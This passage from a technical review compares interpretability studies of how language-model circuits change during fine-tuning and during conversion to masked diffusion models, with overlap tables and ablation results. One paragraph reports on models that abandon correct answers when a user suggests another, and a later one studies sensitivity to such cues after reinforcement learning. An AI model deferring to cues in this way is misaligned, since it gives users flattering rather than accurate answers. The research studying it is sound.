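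The ratio is weaker evidence for this than it seems. A component stays in the circuit until it loses its last edge, so one with 20 edges could exchange 19 of them and still count as unchanged. Edges would therefore change faster than components even if the differences were mostly noise. The researchers measured how much circuits varied when they altered some of the prompts, but they did not subtract that variation from their rate of change.

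There is still good reason to expect Wang, Hu and colleagues' result to differ from Prakash and colleagues'. Llama could already track boxes fairly well, so training could improve a mechanism that already worked. A circuit that faithfully reproduces a model with 18% accuracy mostly reproduces wrong answers, and getting the sums right may require new connections. But the studies also differ in that Wang, Hu and colleagues trained on the tested tasks and compared edges, while Prakash and colleagues studied a side effect of other training and compared heads.

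*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which varied initial ability more directly, supports part of this explanation. It followed circuits through the fine-tuning of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Circuits changed less on tasks the models had already mastered, but they still changed considerably on gendered pronouns, where initial accuracy was above 85%.

The distance measure adds up the absolute change in every edge's effect, so it cannot distinguish strengthening from rearrangement. If two edges have effects of 2 and 1, doubling both gives a distance of 3, and so does changing them to 0.5 and 2.5. On induction, attention components changed about twice as much as MLP components. The attention scores also agreed less between random samples of the data (a rank correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.85 for MLP components), so some of that change may be noise.

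Chen, Chen and colleagues also tried updating only the old circuit's 800 components when training on arithmetic. This worked no better than updating 800 random components with the same mix of attention and MLP parts. Updating the components of a circuit taken from an already tuned model worked substantially better.

This fits a result from Wang, Hu and colleagues, who gave extra trainable capacity to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on sums up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five randomly chosen layers. Their method also needs a circuit found after tuning, so neither result shows that the base model's circuit can be used to predict which parts of the model training will change.

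### From left-to-right prediction to masked diffusion

Some training changes how a model generates text. A masked diffusion model starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several steps. It can fill them in any order, rather than from left to right, and it uses the text on both sides.

In *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Kong, Lee and Jo (2026) studied two conversions, from Qwen2.5-7B to Dream and from LLaMA-2-7B to DiffuLLaMA, using four tasks. Two of the tasks, IOI and greater-than, need only the preceding text. The other two, Countdown and semantic infilling, depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and in semantic infilling it must supply a phrase missing from the middle of a sentence.

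For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores and compared the 100 most influential components. They also calculated the circuit's average depth, where *A* is the total attribution score in layer *ℓ*:

$$\text{average layer} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

| Task | Base model | Edge overlap | Component overlap | Average layer, before and after |
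|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen | 0.193 | 0.105 | 17.5, 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA | 0.088 | 0.124 | 18.2, 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen | 0.290 | 0.515 | 18.7, 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA | 0.054 | 0.117 | 17.3, 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen | 0.008 | 0.093 | 16.5, 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA | 0.032 | 0.081 | 17.1, 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen | 0.225 | 0.429 | 13.7, 3.8 |
| Infilling | LLaMA | 0.018 | 0.124 | 13.1, 3.9 |

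Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion largely preserves the circuits for IOI and greater-than but rewires those for Countdown and infilling, moving their computation into early layers. The contrast between IOI and Countdown is convincing. On IOI, Qwen and Dream have an edge overlap of 0.193, which means that they share about 324 of the 1,000 edges in each circuit. Random selections would share about three at most. Ablating the shared edges reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while ablating the same number of unshared edges left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, the two models share only about 16 edges. Ablating highly ranked components in layers 2 to 8 of the converted model lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while control ablations left it at 89.4%.

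Infilling is harder to classify. In the Qwen pair, the infilling circuits overlap more than the IOI circuits do, so the case for rewiring depends on the change in depth. Yet when Kong and colleagues varied the number of filling-in steps, the infilling circuit moved only about three layers earlier, less than the greater-than circuit did. Component overlap does not clearly divide the tasks either, because in the Qwen pair the overlaps for IOI and Countdown are both only slightly above the roughly 0.07 expected by chance.

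Among the circuits in these studies, the one for Countdown is the most likely to have been replaced. But the evidence covers only the 20% of Countdown prompts that both models in a pair solved, and the researchers did not test the base model's circuit inside the converted model. The conversions changed the training data and the direction of attention as well as the objective, so the cause of the rewiring is unclear.

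### Checking a base circuit in a tuned model

A circuit found in a base model is a reasonable first hypothesis for the circuit in its fine-tuned version, especially if the base model could already do the task and both versions generate text in the same way. The hypothesis still needs testing, which has to start with prompts that both models can handle.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, show that the prompt format can distort the apparent effect of fine-tuning. They studied models that abandon a correct answer after a cue such as "I think the answer is B". In chat format, fine-tuning seemed to increase this tendency in four of six models. But most of the base models could hardly answer questions in that format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four models.

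Researchers can transfer the base model's circuit to the fine-tuned model, edge by edge, and compare how well it works there with random circuits of the same size. They also need to search the fine-tuned model separately, because the old circuit may still work but miss something that fine-tuning added. They should compare the overlap between the old and new circuits with the overlap between circuits found by repeated searches within each model.

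Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to follow the prompt when it contradicts a memorised fact. They ablated each of the model's 336 attention heads individually, before and after several kinds of training. Seven or eight of the eight most important heads for this task were always the same, and none of them were among the top eight for a memory-recall task. Ablating the eight heads lowered the logit difference by 6.76 on the trained task and by only 0.35 on recall.

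They also estimated, before training, a direction in the residual stream that separates following the prompt from following memory. After training the model on preferred and rejected answers, they subtracted this direction, which reduced the rate of following the prompt to 42.5%, compared with 70.1% for random directions. It also left more answers that matched neither the prompt nor memory. This is strong evidence that the training reused what was already in the starting model, but that model had already been instruction-tuned. The evidence also covers only heads and a direction, not the edges between them.

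Swapping internal states between checkpoints can test whether a change in the circuit explains a change in behaviour. In both Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. When the prompt suggested an answer, the swap moved each checkpoint's sensitivity to the cue 61–73% of the way to the other's. Some random sets of layers in Tulu initially had equally large effects, because they included the layer with the main head that writes the cued answer. New controls that avoided this layer all moved sensitivity less than 30% of the way.

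A circuit that no longer seems to matter after fine-tuning may be dormant. *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain et al., 2024) found that fine-tuning usually added a minimal "wrapper" over existing capabilities, and that a few more gradient steps on a relevant task could revive those capabilities. Brief retraining can therefore help distinguish a suppressed circuit from a lost one. Researchers would still need to check that the recovered behaviour uses the old components, because the model could have quickly learned a new way to do the task.
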